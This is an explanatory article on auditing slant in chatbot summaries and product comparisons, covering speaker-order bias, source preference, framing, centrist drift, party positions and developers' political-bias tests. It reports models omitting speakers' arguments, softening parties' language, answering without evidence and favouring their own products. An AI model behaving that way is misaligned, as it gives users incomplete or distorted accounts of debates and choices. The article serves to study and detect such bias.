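Suppose a summary reports Clarke as saying that the loan would be €6 million and that the network would be slow. Clarke never mentioned speed, so precision is 1/2. The summary omits the sign-up threshold and the school budget, so it covers one of Clarke's three points, and recall is 1/3. The four-sentence summary doesn't mention Clarke, so Clarke's recall is 0. Precision is 1 by the study's convention, because nothing Clarke said is misreported.

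Scoring each speaker separately matters because a summary can attribute the right words to the wrong people. The researchers show this with a toy debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste and Ringo prefers pastries. When they compared the whole summary with the whole debate, a version that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored 0.72, while a legitimate paraphrase scored only 0.62. When they scored each speaker separately, the swapped version fell to 0.50 and the paraphrase to 0.56. The paraphrase now scored higher, as it should, but the margin was small, so a score for one speech is weak evidence and an average over many speeches is more reliable.

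### Speaking order, language and party

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether speaking order had an effect by fitting a curve to a score that combines precision and recall. The values below are calculated from their published coefficients for speakers at the very start, the middle and the end of a debate.

| Model | One-step summary: start / middle / end | Multi-step summary: start / middle / end |
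|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 / 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.38 / 0.26 / 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 / 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 / 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.09 / 0.09 |

In one-step summaries, the Claude models favoured early speakers, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late ones and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 showed only a mild decline. Clarke and Dunn, who spoke third and fourth of six, would be in the worst position for most of these models.

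Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers had no reliable effect on the order bias. It also made GPT-5 represent speakers less accurately overall, with the score for a middle speaker falling from 0.42 to 0.28 by the same calculation.

The multi-step method worked better. The model first summarises each speech separately, under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal. It then combines all the positions into one text, all the arguments into another, and so on, and finally merges these texts. A typical debate of 25 speeches takes about 30 requests this way instead of one. The method raised the middle speakers' scores in every model, but it lowered the early speakers' scores with the Claude models and GPT-5. The choice of model mattered even more, since GPT-5 represented middle speakers better in one step than any other model did in several.

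The method did not remove the other two gaps. Speakers of languages with fewer Wikipedia articles, the study's proxy for training data, fared worse than English speakers, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. The translations may have lost content, and the software that scores the match may be weaker in those languages, so it isn't clear that the summarising model caused the gap.

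The party gap is easier to attribute to the summaries. After adjusting for speaking order, the Claude models represented left-of-centre groups more completely than others, and so did Phi-4 once the multi-step method had reduced the order bias. The difference was mainly in how much of each group's speeches the summaries included (recall), not in how accurately they reported them. The comparison doesn't adjust for how long or specific each speech was, so differences between the speeches could explain some of the gap.

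Summaries of public consultations also represent minority opinions less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on two questions with 1,000 opinions each, and scored how well a summary represented each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions from people who thought most Americans disagreed with them scored up to 0.08 lower than others on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on how AI had changed their lives. Opinions that software identified as unusual scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower, while randomly chosen groups differed by no more than 0.002. If space should be proportional to support, some gap is defensible, because a short summary can't give a sentence to a view that one person in a thousand holds. But this reasoning wouldn't apply to the loan, because half the council raised it.

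### Which sources the model prefers

A chatbot summarising a dispute from the web must choose which articles to use, because the set of participants is not fixed as it is in a parliamentary transcript.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a source's name affects that choice. The researchers gave 12 small and mid-sized models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet names, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently preferred certain outlets, and the larger models had stronger preferences.

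In a more realistic test, the models chose between three real articles about the same event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The test covered 3,855 events, with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. The models were more likely to choose a right-leaning article when it carried the name of one of those outlets. Telling the models not to be biased had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

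Preferring reputable sources is often sensible. When choosing papers for a reading list, the models picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons for medical papers but only 19% for papers on computer vision, so they took expertise into account. Reputation also helps when nobody can check a claim directly. But a reputation for accuracy is a poor guide to whose arguments belong in a summary. If the council's opponents publish mainly on an obscure local website, the model may leave out the loan because of how it chooses its sources. Khan and colleagues measured the choice of a single article, so it is unknown how much of this preference carries over to a summary of ten.

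### What counts as framing

*Frame In, Frame Out* examines how models frame a single source, using one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. It counts a summary as framed if it presents the event through a recognisable interpretation, for instance by using evaluative words, assigning blame or selectively omitting facts. For one article, the human summary reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat in South African burgers and sausages. A model's summary left out the species and described a "growing scandal" over meat products that contain animals.

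An expert in linguistics labelled 320 summaries and settled doubtful cases with a second expert. Three GPT models labelled all 15,499 summaries by majority vote. Their agreement with the experts was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The study then corrected the models' labels for their typical errors. The experts found framing in 77.8% of the summaries the models had labeled as framed, and in 16.3% of those labeled as not framed. A "framed" label therefore counts as 0.778 of a framed summary, and a "not framed" label as 0.163. If the models label 60 of 100 summaries as framed, the estimated rate is (60 × 0.778 + 40 × 0.163) / 100, or 53%.

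The rate for human-written summaries was about the same for political news and 31% for health and science. Of the 27 summarisation models, the more capable ones, such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA, often exceeded the human rate in both areas. Older models such as BART often stayed below it, partly because their summaries were too poor to express an interpretation. The correction is the same for every model, so the comparison would be inaccurate if the three GPT models misjudge fluent summaries more often than clumsy ones.

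All 27 models, including T5, GPT-2, GPT-3 and early versions of Claude and LLaMA, are now out of date. Their summaries come from two collections published in 2024. The labels also don't record which side a frame favours, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean slant.

### Towards the centre, or away from it

*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) examined the political leaning of summaries. Nine models summarised 1,000 news articles, a third each from the left, centre and right, under instructions to be faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro then classified the leaning of every summary. The table shows how often Gemini's label matched the requested leaning or, for the faithful summaries, the original article's leaning.

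| Model | Faithful | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 44% | 95% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 89% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 85% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41% | 52% | 32% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 41% | 12% | 7% |

Most of the mismatched summaries were centrist, and Kennedy and colleagues conclude that models systematically tend towards centrist framing. They suggest cautious safety training as a possible cause, but didn't test it. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) describes a similar mechanism, in which training on human feedback gradually removes intensifiers and evaluative adjectives.

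The figures for faithful summaries are weak evidence of drift. When the same nine models classified full articles, none matched more than 48% of the labels, and the commercial models, including Gemini 3 Pro, called too many articles centrist. A judge like that would label many summaries centrist even if they preserved the articles' leanings perfectly. The results for requested leanings are more convincing, because the same judge recognised nearly all of Grok's left-leaning summaries. But those results show how well models produce slant on request, which someone asking for an objective summary doesn't want.

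Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. They used the summary features in Chrome, Edge and Comet, Perplexity's browser, to collect 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles. About 31% of articles with an ideological slant got a more neutral summary, and about 95% of neutral articles got a neutral one.

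The softening wasn't always even. Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, though Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally. Across the browsers, 41% of articles favourable to Republicans got a more neutral summary, compared with 23% of articles hostile to them. The figures for Democrats were 35% and 33%. Xia and colleagues think the difference may reflect how the original articles were worded. If praise of Republicans is mostly in adjectives and criticism mostly in reported events, a summary that drops adjectives will remove more of the praise, even if it treats both parties the same way.

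Other studies found movement away from the centre. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) gave 13 open models equal numbers of left, centre and right articles about the same events. A classifier assigned only 4% to 22% of the summaries' content to the centre, instead of the expected third. The conflict with Kennedy and colleagues' findings may arise partly because each study relied on one automatic judge, and the judges may define the centre differently. Prompts asking for fairness also made the summaries less complete, as the summaries mentioned a smaller share of the people, places and organisations in the articles.

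Models often make mild views stronger when they write an argument instead of summarising one. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, had models argue for an assigned position on 112 debate topics, then asked the same model to identify the position from the text alone. GPT-5.4 correctly identified "agree strongly" more than 99% of the time but "agree" only 15% of the time, usually mistaking it for strong agreement. A chatbot might exaggerate a councillor's brief remark when expanding it into a paragraph, even if it would tone down a long speech when summarising it.

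### Neutral wording and real disagreement

Whether softening makes a summary more neutral depends on whose words the model softens. If a reporter calls the network plan reckless, the reader loses little when the summary drops the adjective. But if Clarke says that the loan could take money from the school, and the summary mentions only "concerns about funding", the reader doesn't learn why Clarke voted that way. The vaguer version also makes the two sides look closer to agreement than they are, as if better budgeting might satisfy everyone.

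A summary can report strong positions without taking a side. For example, "Clarke warned that the loan could cut the school budget" keeps Clarke's argument without endorsing it. Toning down Clarke's warning while quoting Fox's hopes for new employers in full would be slanted, even if the summary read more calmly than the debate. Toning down everyone equally would be fairer, but it would still understate how sharply the council is divided. A single left, centre or right label for a whole summary can't distinguish these cases, so a move towards the centre could mean that the summary editorialises less or that it leaves out more of the disagreement.

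### Party positions when the evidence is poor

*Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two, because it compares a model's answer with a passage stating one party's position. The positions are official ones from popular voting guides for the 2025 elections in Germany and the Netherlands. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash received a passage and described the party's view on a given proposal. Three LLM judges then answered yes-or-no questions about whether the description was accurate, avoided taking sides and expressed the right degree of certainty.

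With clear passages, the German answers scored 97% on average, and party scores ranged only from 94% to 99%. The average fell to 86% when the passage was missing, 85% when it was vague and 80% when the model got two contradictory passages. The gaps between parties also widened, especially for Qwen. In the Dutch test, scores were higher and the gaps were smaller.

The largest German gap appeared when there was no passage, with Qwen scoring 28 points lower for the left-wing party Die Linke than for the other parties. Qwen usually noted that it had no evidence but often answered from memory anyway, most of all for Die Linke, whereas GPT-5.4 declined to answer every time. Of Qwen's answers from memory, 79% matched the party's real position, so the low score mostly reflects answering without evidence, not getting the party wrong. Such answers are still risky, since a party can change its position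 after the model's training ends.

Contradictory passages caused omissions like the one in the council summary. In the German test, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted the position in whichever passage came first and didn't mention that the other passage contradicted it. A voter would see only a confident account of the party's view. Claude referred to both positions without fully covering either.

The models rarely praised or criticised a party, but they sometimes softened its language, even when the evidence was clear. In Germany, this happened most with the far-right AfD and least with the centre-left SPD. When Peters and colleagues replaced the party names with labels such as "Party A", GPT-5.4 softened the passages less, especially for the AfD. Only the names had changed, so they probably caused some of the softening. This is better evidence of slant than a difference between parties alone.

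The size of this effect is uncertain. The judges agreed less about softening than about the other signs of partiality, and the effect of removing the names didn't recur in the Netherlands. Another model had already rewritten the parties' statements to a standard length, sometimes adding rhetorical emphasis, so an answer that seems to soften the passage may be closer to what the party originally wrote. This padding doesn't seem to explain the differences between parties, because passages that were lengthened more were no more likely to be softened.

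## How to measure slant in a comparison

An accurate table can still be slanted by its options, criteria, order or wording. A test of one part can miss a fault in another, so a thorough audit scores each part separately. Each score needs a baseline, such as an independent list of options or a second answer to the same question.

### Scoring the broadband table

The tester first gets a list of the available plans from a source other than the chatbot. The invented town has eight plans, and five of them are undominated: Alder, Birch, Cedar, Hazel and Willow. The chatbot compared only Maple, Elm and Oak, and Maple came out best.

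| Part | What the tester measures | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Undominated plans in the answer | 0 of 5 | Three random plans would include 1.9 on average |
| Dominated picks | Plans in the answer that any available plan dominates | 3 of 3 | Three random plans would include 1.1 on average |
| Criteria | Price, set-up fee, speed and contract | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Order | Agreement with the order by two-year cost (Kendall's tau) | −1 | 1 |
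| Wording | Maple's share of the words in the notes | 11 of 17 (65%) | 33% |
| Verdict | Extra cost of Maple over Cedar in two years | €168 | €0 |

The order score is as low as it can be because the chatbot sorted the rows by monthly price, which happens to reverse their order by two-year cost. Counting words is a crude test of the notes, and it's better to check whether each compliment also applies to the rivals. For example, the notes praise Maple for having room for several video streams, but its rivals have room for them too. The check for dominated plans has to cover the whole market, because Maple is the fastest of the three plans in the answer and would pass a check limited to those.

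One bad table could still be chance, since a chatbot that chose three of the eight plans at random would pick these three once in 56 answers on average. The tester therefore asks many times, in new chats and in different words, and counts how often each plan appears. Suppose Maple appears in 34 of 40 answers and Cedar in 6, when random choice would put each in about 15. Cedar beats Maple on everything this household asked for, so the difference counts as slant.

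For the remaining steps, the tester pastes all eight plans into the chat. The tester shuffles the plans to see whether their order changes the model's pick. In a second test, the tester swaps two plans' names, leaving every price, speed and contract in place, to see whether the names change the pick. For this test, the model must choose only from the pasted plans, because a model that finds its own options would look up different facts for a different name.

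### When opposite errors cancel out

Combining these results into one slant score can hide the slant. Alder and Birch suit the household about equally well, so a fair chatbot should name them about equally often and describe them equally warmly. Suppose a chatbot names Birch in 90% of its answers and Alder in 50%, a 40-point tilt towards Birch. When both appear, Alder gets the warmer note in 70% of answers and Birch in 30%, a 40-point tilt towards Alder. The average tilt is zero, but the warmer notes don't make up for the omissions, because half of the households never see Alder at all.

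*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), an audit of models that return a choice with a probability instead of text, reports a similar cancellation. One test presented two sentences and asked whether the first was more stereotypical than the second. In an extreme case, the probability of identifying the more stereotypical sentence was 1.00 in one order and 0.005 in the other. The average of 0.50 looks like guessing, although the order of the sentences determined nearly every answer.

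A model's refusal to choose can also hide a slant. On ambiguous questions about people, one commercial model in the audit chose the "unknown" option 99.5% of the time, but the probabilities it gave to the other options still leaned towards the stereotype. Chatbot users don't normally see these probabilities.

The tester could add up the sizes of the tilts and ignore their direction, so that opposite tilts don't cancel. This total would be above zero even for an unbiased model, because two long answers always differ a little. To interpret it, the tester needs to know how large it would be without any slant.

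### How much changes by chance

Suppose the tester gives the chatbot only Alder and Birch, asks for a pick, then swaps their names and asks again. In 12 of 40 such pairs, the chatbot switches to the other set of figures after the swap. The tester also sends 40 pairs of identical requests, and the pick changes in 8 of them. The difference between 12 and 8 could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence that the names affect the pick.

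The direction of the changes is more informative. If the names made no difference, the chatbot should stick with the name Birch about as often as with Alder. If it sticks with Birch in 11 of the 12 pairs and with Alder in one, a result this lopsided would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) included this kind of noise baseline in a test of how models treat countries. They wrote 61 scenarios in which one country violates international law against another. Seven open models classified the violation, rated its severity or defended one of the countries, then did the same with the countries' names swapped. An LLM judge scored how much the two answers differed in wording, seriousness, depth of argument, legal standards and blame, with up to 3 points for each and a maximum total of 15.

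As controls, the researchers made the same exchange with invented countries and with pairs that have no recent conflict, such as France and Germany. They also measured the effect of rewording a prompt's opening sentence. Exchanging the names raised the total by 1.24 points more than rewording did for countries in conflict or tension, and by 0.57 points more for the control countries. Nearly half of the apparent effect therefore occurs even without a dispute, which leaves about 0.67 points to attribute to the conflict.

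Without the baselines, a tester might also have tried to fix the wrong fault. Depth of argument had the highest score of the five, 1.18 out of 3, but it also scored 1.00 for the control countries and 0.94 after harmless rewording. The score for loaded wording rose the most from the control countries to those in conflict.

Refusals distorted the totals in both directions. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario as wrong for only one of the two countries in 22% of the conflict pairs, and its total fell from 4.96 to 3.27 when the researchers left out pairs with such rejections. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest total, 2.87, partly because it often refused both versions, and a chatbot that declined to compare any broadband plans would look fair by this measure for the same reason.

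A name can also carry relevant information. One country's attack on another may be more plausible than the reverse, and Abboud and colleagues acknowledge that their controls can't fully separate bias from a model's estimate of plausibility. In the broadband test, the model's training data might show that Maple's network often fails. If the tester's figures leave out reliability, a warning about Maple could be good advice.

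### Repeating a question and rephrasing it

An answer can also depend on how the question is worded. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, using five wordings of the same question. For 17.1% of model-stereotype pairs, at least one wording changed the answer. But asking five times gives an answer many chances to change, so it is fairer to compare three wordings with three identical requests. Answers changed in 10.5% of cases with different wordings and in 6.3% with identical requests, so more than half of the instability was not due to wording.

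The same study tested how best to use a fixed number of requests. With 200 answers per model, an audit that used a single prompt template missed the model's overall bias score by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Spreading the 200 answers at random over hundreds of templates reduced the error to 1.9 points, and balancing the types of prompt barely reduced it further. The overall score came from the study's own templates, so the errors show how well a sample represents those templates, not real users. Even so, a broadband tester with 40 requests should probably use many different wordings and repeat just enough of them to measure the noise.

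Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, measured which preferences persist when the scenario changes. They wrote 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as a random popular butterfly, and sent each one 30 times. They then asked for the same kind of choice in 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They scored the depth of a bias by multiplying the favourite answer's frequency in the first condition by its frequency in the second.

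| Request to one model | Favourite answer | Repeated request | New situations | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random popular butterfly | Monarch | 100% | 93% | 0.93 |
| Random number | 42 | 73% | 13% | 0.09 |

Across four models, one answer came up more than 65% of the time for an average of 53% of the requests. Only about a quarter of these preferences held in the new situations by the study's standard, a depth above 0.40. Repeating one wording throughout an audit could therefore make a quirk of that wording look like a lasting preference.

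A shallow preference can still harm people who happen to use the wording that triggers it. A deep preference isn't necessarily slant, at least when the question has a good answer. If a chatbot picks Cedar however the household phrases its question, that is probably because Cedar is a good plan. Repeating and rephrasing the question measures how stable a tilt is, but the tester still needs the list of plans to judge whether the tilt is justified.

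### The developers' own tests

AI companies have concentrated on politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 paired prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in a pair make the same request from opposing political viewpoints, and the tasks range from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded separately whether both prompts received equally thorough help, whether the answers acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model being tested refused.

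Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on equal help, which Anthropic calls even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). The conditions favoured Claude somewhat, because it ran with a system prompt that asks for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. The two Claude models scored almost the same on even-handedness, but a separate measure showed that Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

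Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8 acknowledges opposing views substantially more often than Opus 4.7. In October 2026 the company gave three newer models a score of 99% on even-handedness, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, found no published number of pairs, grader or margin of error for that score. In its own test of two of the models, a judge from another company rated them even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. The sample is small enough that even a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 8%.

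The test can detect a strong slant, even though some models score near 100%. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026), a small Llama model trained on articles with a progressive or conservative slant scored about 50% on Anthropic's prompts, compared with 82% for the original model. Nobody has run the same check with a model trained to leave out one side's best argument but otherwise write evenly.

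OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores each answer alone. Its roughly 500 prompts cover 100 topics, with five per topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than others, and refusing without good reason.

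The score runs from 0 to 1, and a lower score means less bias. The worst results for older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias appeared mostly with charged prompts, and strongly liberal prompts had the largest effect. Uneven coverage was among the three most common faults.

OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show political bias. This figure is hard to interpret because most replies aren't about politics. If one reply in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all replies would be 1% of the political ones.

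### What those tests leave out

Neither company's test covers the choice of products, dominated options or the order of a list, and both cover omitted arguments only in part. The summary of the council debate mentioned the roadworks, so it might pass a check for opposing views even though it left out the loan. OpenAI's measure of uneven coverage should penalise this, but only if the grader has information about the loan. OpenAI wrote reference answers to help develop and check the grading, but it doesn't describe giving the grader an independent list of arguments for each topic.

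OpenAI explicitly excludes web search and the selection of sources from its test. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports on an audit of both. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites, examined 168 answers about elections from seven chatbots. In 48.2% of them, the chatbot cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Citing a partisan site doesn't by itself make an answer slanted, but a test without web search can't measure whether it does.

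Both companies also set their own standard of neutrality. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a test that instead uses the positions of Sweden's parliamentary parties. Researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 issues and compared each text's stance with those positions. Texts from five of the models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok's deviated on migration, crime and gender.

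The political middle is a questionable standard because it moves when the parties do. A model could also average out to the middle by siding with the left on taxes and the right on migration, so results for single issues are more informative than an overall position.

### Neutrality as balanced approval

Stray and colleagues let people on both sides of an issue judge the answers. As in the search for dominated plans, they first discard any answer if another has more approval from one side and no less from the other. Of the remaining answers, they define the most neutral as the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

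The study used 200 prompts based on Reddit posts, ten for each of 20 issues, with wording that ranged from neutral to strongly charged. Five models gave their ordinary answers. GPT-5.4 also wrote one-sided answers and answers with a short paragraph for each side. The 7,434 participants each read one answer on each of four issues and responded to seven statements about it, which produced 208,152 ratings. The table converts their approval to a scale from 0 to 1.

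| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues on which no other answer dominates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one paragraph per side | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% |

Grok's ordinary answers had as small an average gap between the two sides as the two-paragraph answers, but both sides liked them less. Opposite slants on different topics also offset each other in the average. The liberal side liked Grok's answers more on abortion and universal basic income, while the conservative side liked them more on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

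People's approval of an answer that argued only for their own side averaged about 0.75, and their approval of the balanced two-paragraph answer was less than 0.10 lower, a surprisingly small drop. Abortion was an exception, where approval among conservatives fell by 0.26. Stray and colleagues attribute such large drops to people who object to any mention of the other side. If they are right, low approval doesn't necessarily indicate a biased answer.

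High approval doesn't guarantee a complete answer either. Each participant saw only one answer per issue, so nobody could notice that another answer contained a better argument. A resident who had never heard of the loan might approve of the council summary that omitted it. One of the seven statements was about whether the answer included the participant's own view, but its ratings closely followed those for approval and fairness, so it can't serve as a separate test for omissions.

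Requiring approval from both sides offers some protection, because committed opponents of the network would probably know about the loan and mark the summary down for leaving it out. It would protect less on obscure issues and hardly at all in shopping, where Cedar has no group of supporters to complain. Researchers could measure the problem by showing half of the participants a list of each side's main arguments before they rate the answer. If that half approved less often, the gap would show how much the other half's ratings depended on not knowing what was missing.

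### Judges, names and apps

Most of these tests rely on an LLM judge, and different judges can give very different results, as they did with the sponsored flights. Abboud and colleagues rescored all their answers with a second judge, which gave totals 1.5 to 2.2 points higher for the conflict pairs but ranked the models in nearly the same order. Rankings may therefore be more reliable than scores, although they did change with the judge in Phan and colleagues' test of political wording.

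Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of Anthropic's pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer merely noted that the issue was complex and people disagreed. Claude marked such pairs down, which makes it the better judge for a tester who cares about omissions.

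Judges can also favour one of the options being compared. To check for this, Abboud and colleagues hid the countries' names from the judge, and its scores barely changed. A broadband tester can do the same by replacing the plans' names with letters before a judge compares the notes.

Software that counts options can misread their names. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, the audit of product advice, counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different phones. If two answers list the same five phones but name one of them differently, the software finds six phones, four of them shared, and the similarity score falls from 1 to 0.67. Such errors can hide real findings or create false ones, such as the apparent benefit of a directory listing in Pitenin's census.

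Testers often use an API because it is cheaper and easier to control than the app, but its answers may differ from the app's. For the September 2026 audit, researchers took 117 product questions that people had asked chatbots. They sent each question three times to the consumer websites of ChatGPT and Gemini, and each time sent it to the same company's API a fraction of a second later.

| Average share of source websites in common | ChatGPT | Gemini |
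|---|---|---|
| Consumer site and API, same question | 12.0% | 14.8% |
| Consumer site, question repeated | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| API, question repeated | 37.9% | 43.0% |

The repeated questions provide a noise baseline. Sources varied a great deal even when the same question was repeated on the consumer site, but the overlap between the site and the API was only about half the overlap between those repeats. ChatGPT's API also cited manufacturers more often, while its consumer site relied more on technology magazines. A comparison built from manufacturers' pages might well contain more sales language.

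The researchers couldn't confirm that the ChatGPT site and the API ran the same model, so the access route may not have caused the difference. They compared the sources in this test, not the recommended products. Still, an API audit can miss what users see, as it would have missed most of GPT-4o's preference for itself.

### A check that takes a few minutes

A household can't send hundreds of requests, but it can run a short version before choosing a plan:

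1. Write down what matters before asking, including how to calculate the cost. Here that means the total over 24 months with all fees.
2. Ask for every suitable plan in two new chats, in different words, and combine the lists. Add any plans from an independent comparison site.
3. Take the plan the chatbot recommends and look for another that costs no more, is at least as fast and has no longer a contract.
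4. Paste the combined list into a new chat in a different order, with letters instead of company names, and ask for a pick.
5. Read each compliment or warning as if it stood in a rival's row. If it would be just as true there, ignore it.

With the Maple table, the household would find Cedar on the comparison site, then rule Maple out in the third step without a model's help. In the fifth step, it would discount the remark about video streams. If the pick changes in the fourth step, the cause could be the names, the order or chance, and the household can't tell which. But it knows not to rely on that pick, and can go back to its own criteria.

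The same approach works for the council debate. The resident can give the transcript to two new chats, ask one for the strongest case for the network and the other for the strongest case against it, and then check whether the summary includes the points from both. The loan would probably appear in the case against.

This check can expose a missing plan, a hidden fee or a verdict that depends on the order of the list, but it can't find a plan that is missing from every list the household consults. It also uses too few answers to show that a chatbot is slanted in general or to detect a small slant. A tester would need about 200 answers to tell a chatbot that picks Birch over Alder 60% of the time from one that picks them equally often. The household doesn't need that test, since either plan would suit it.
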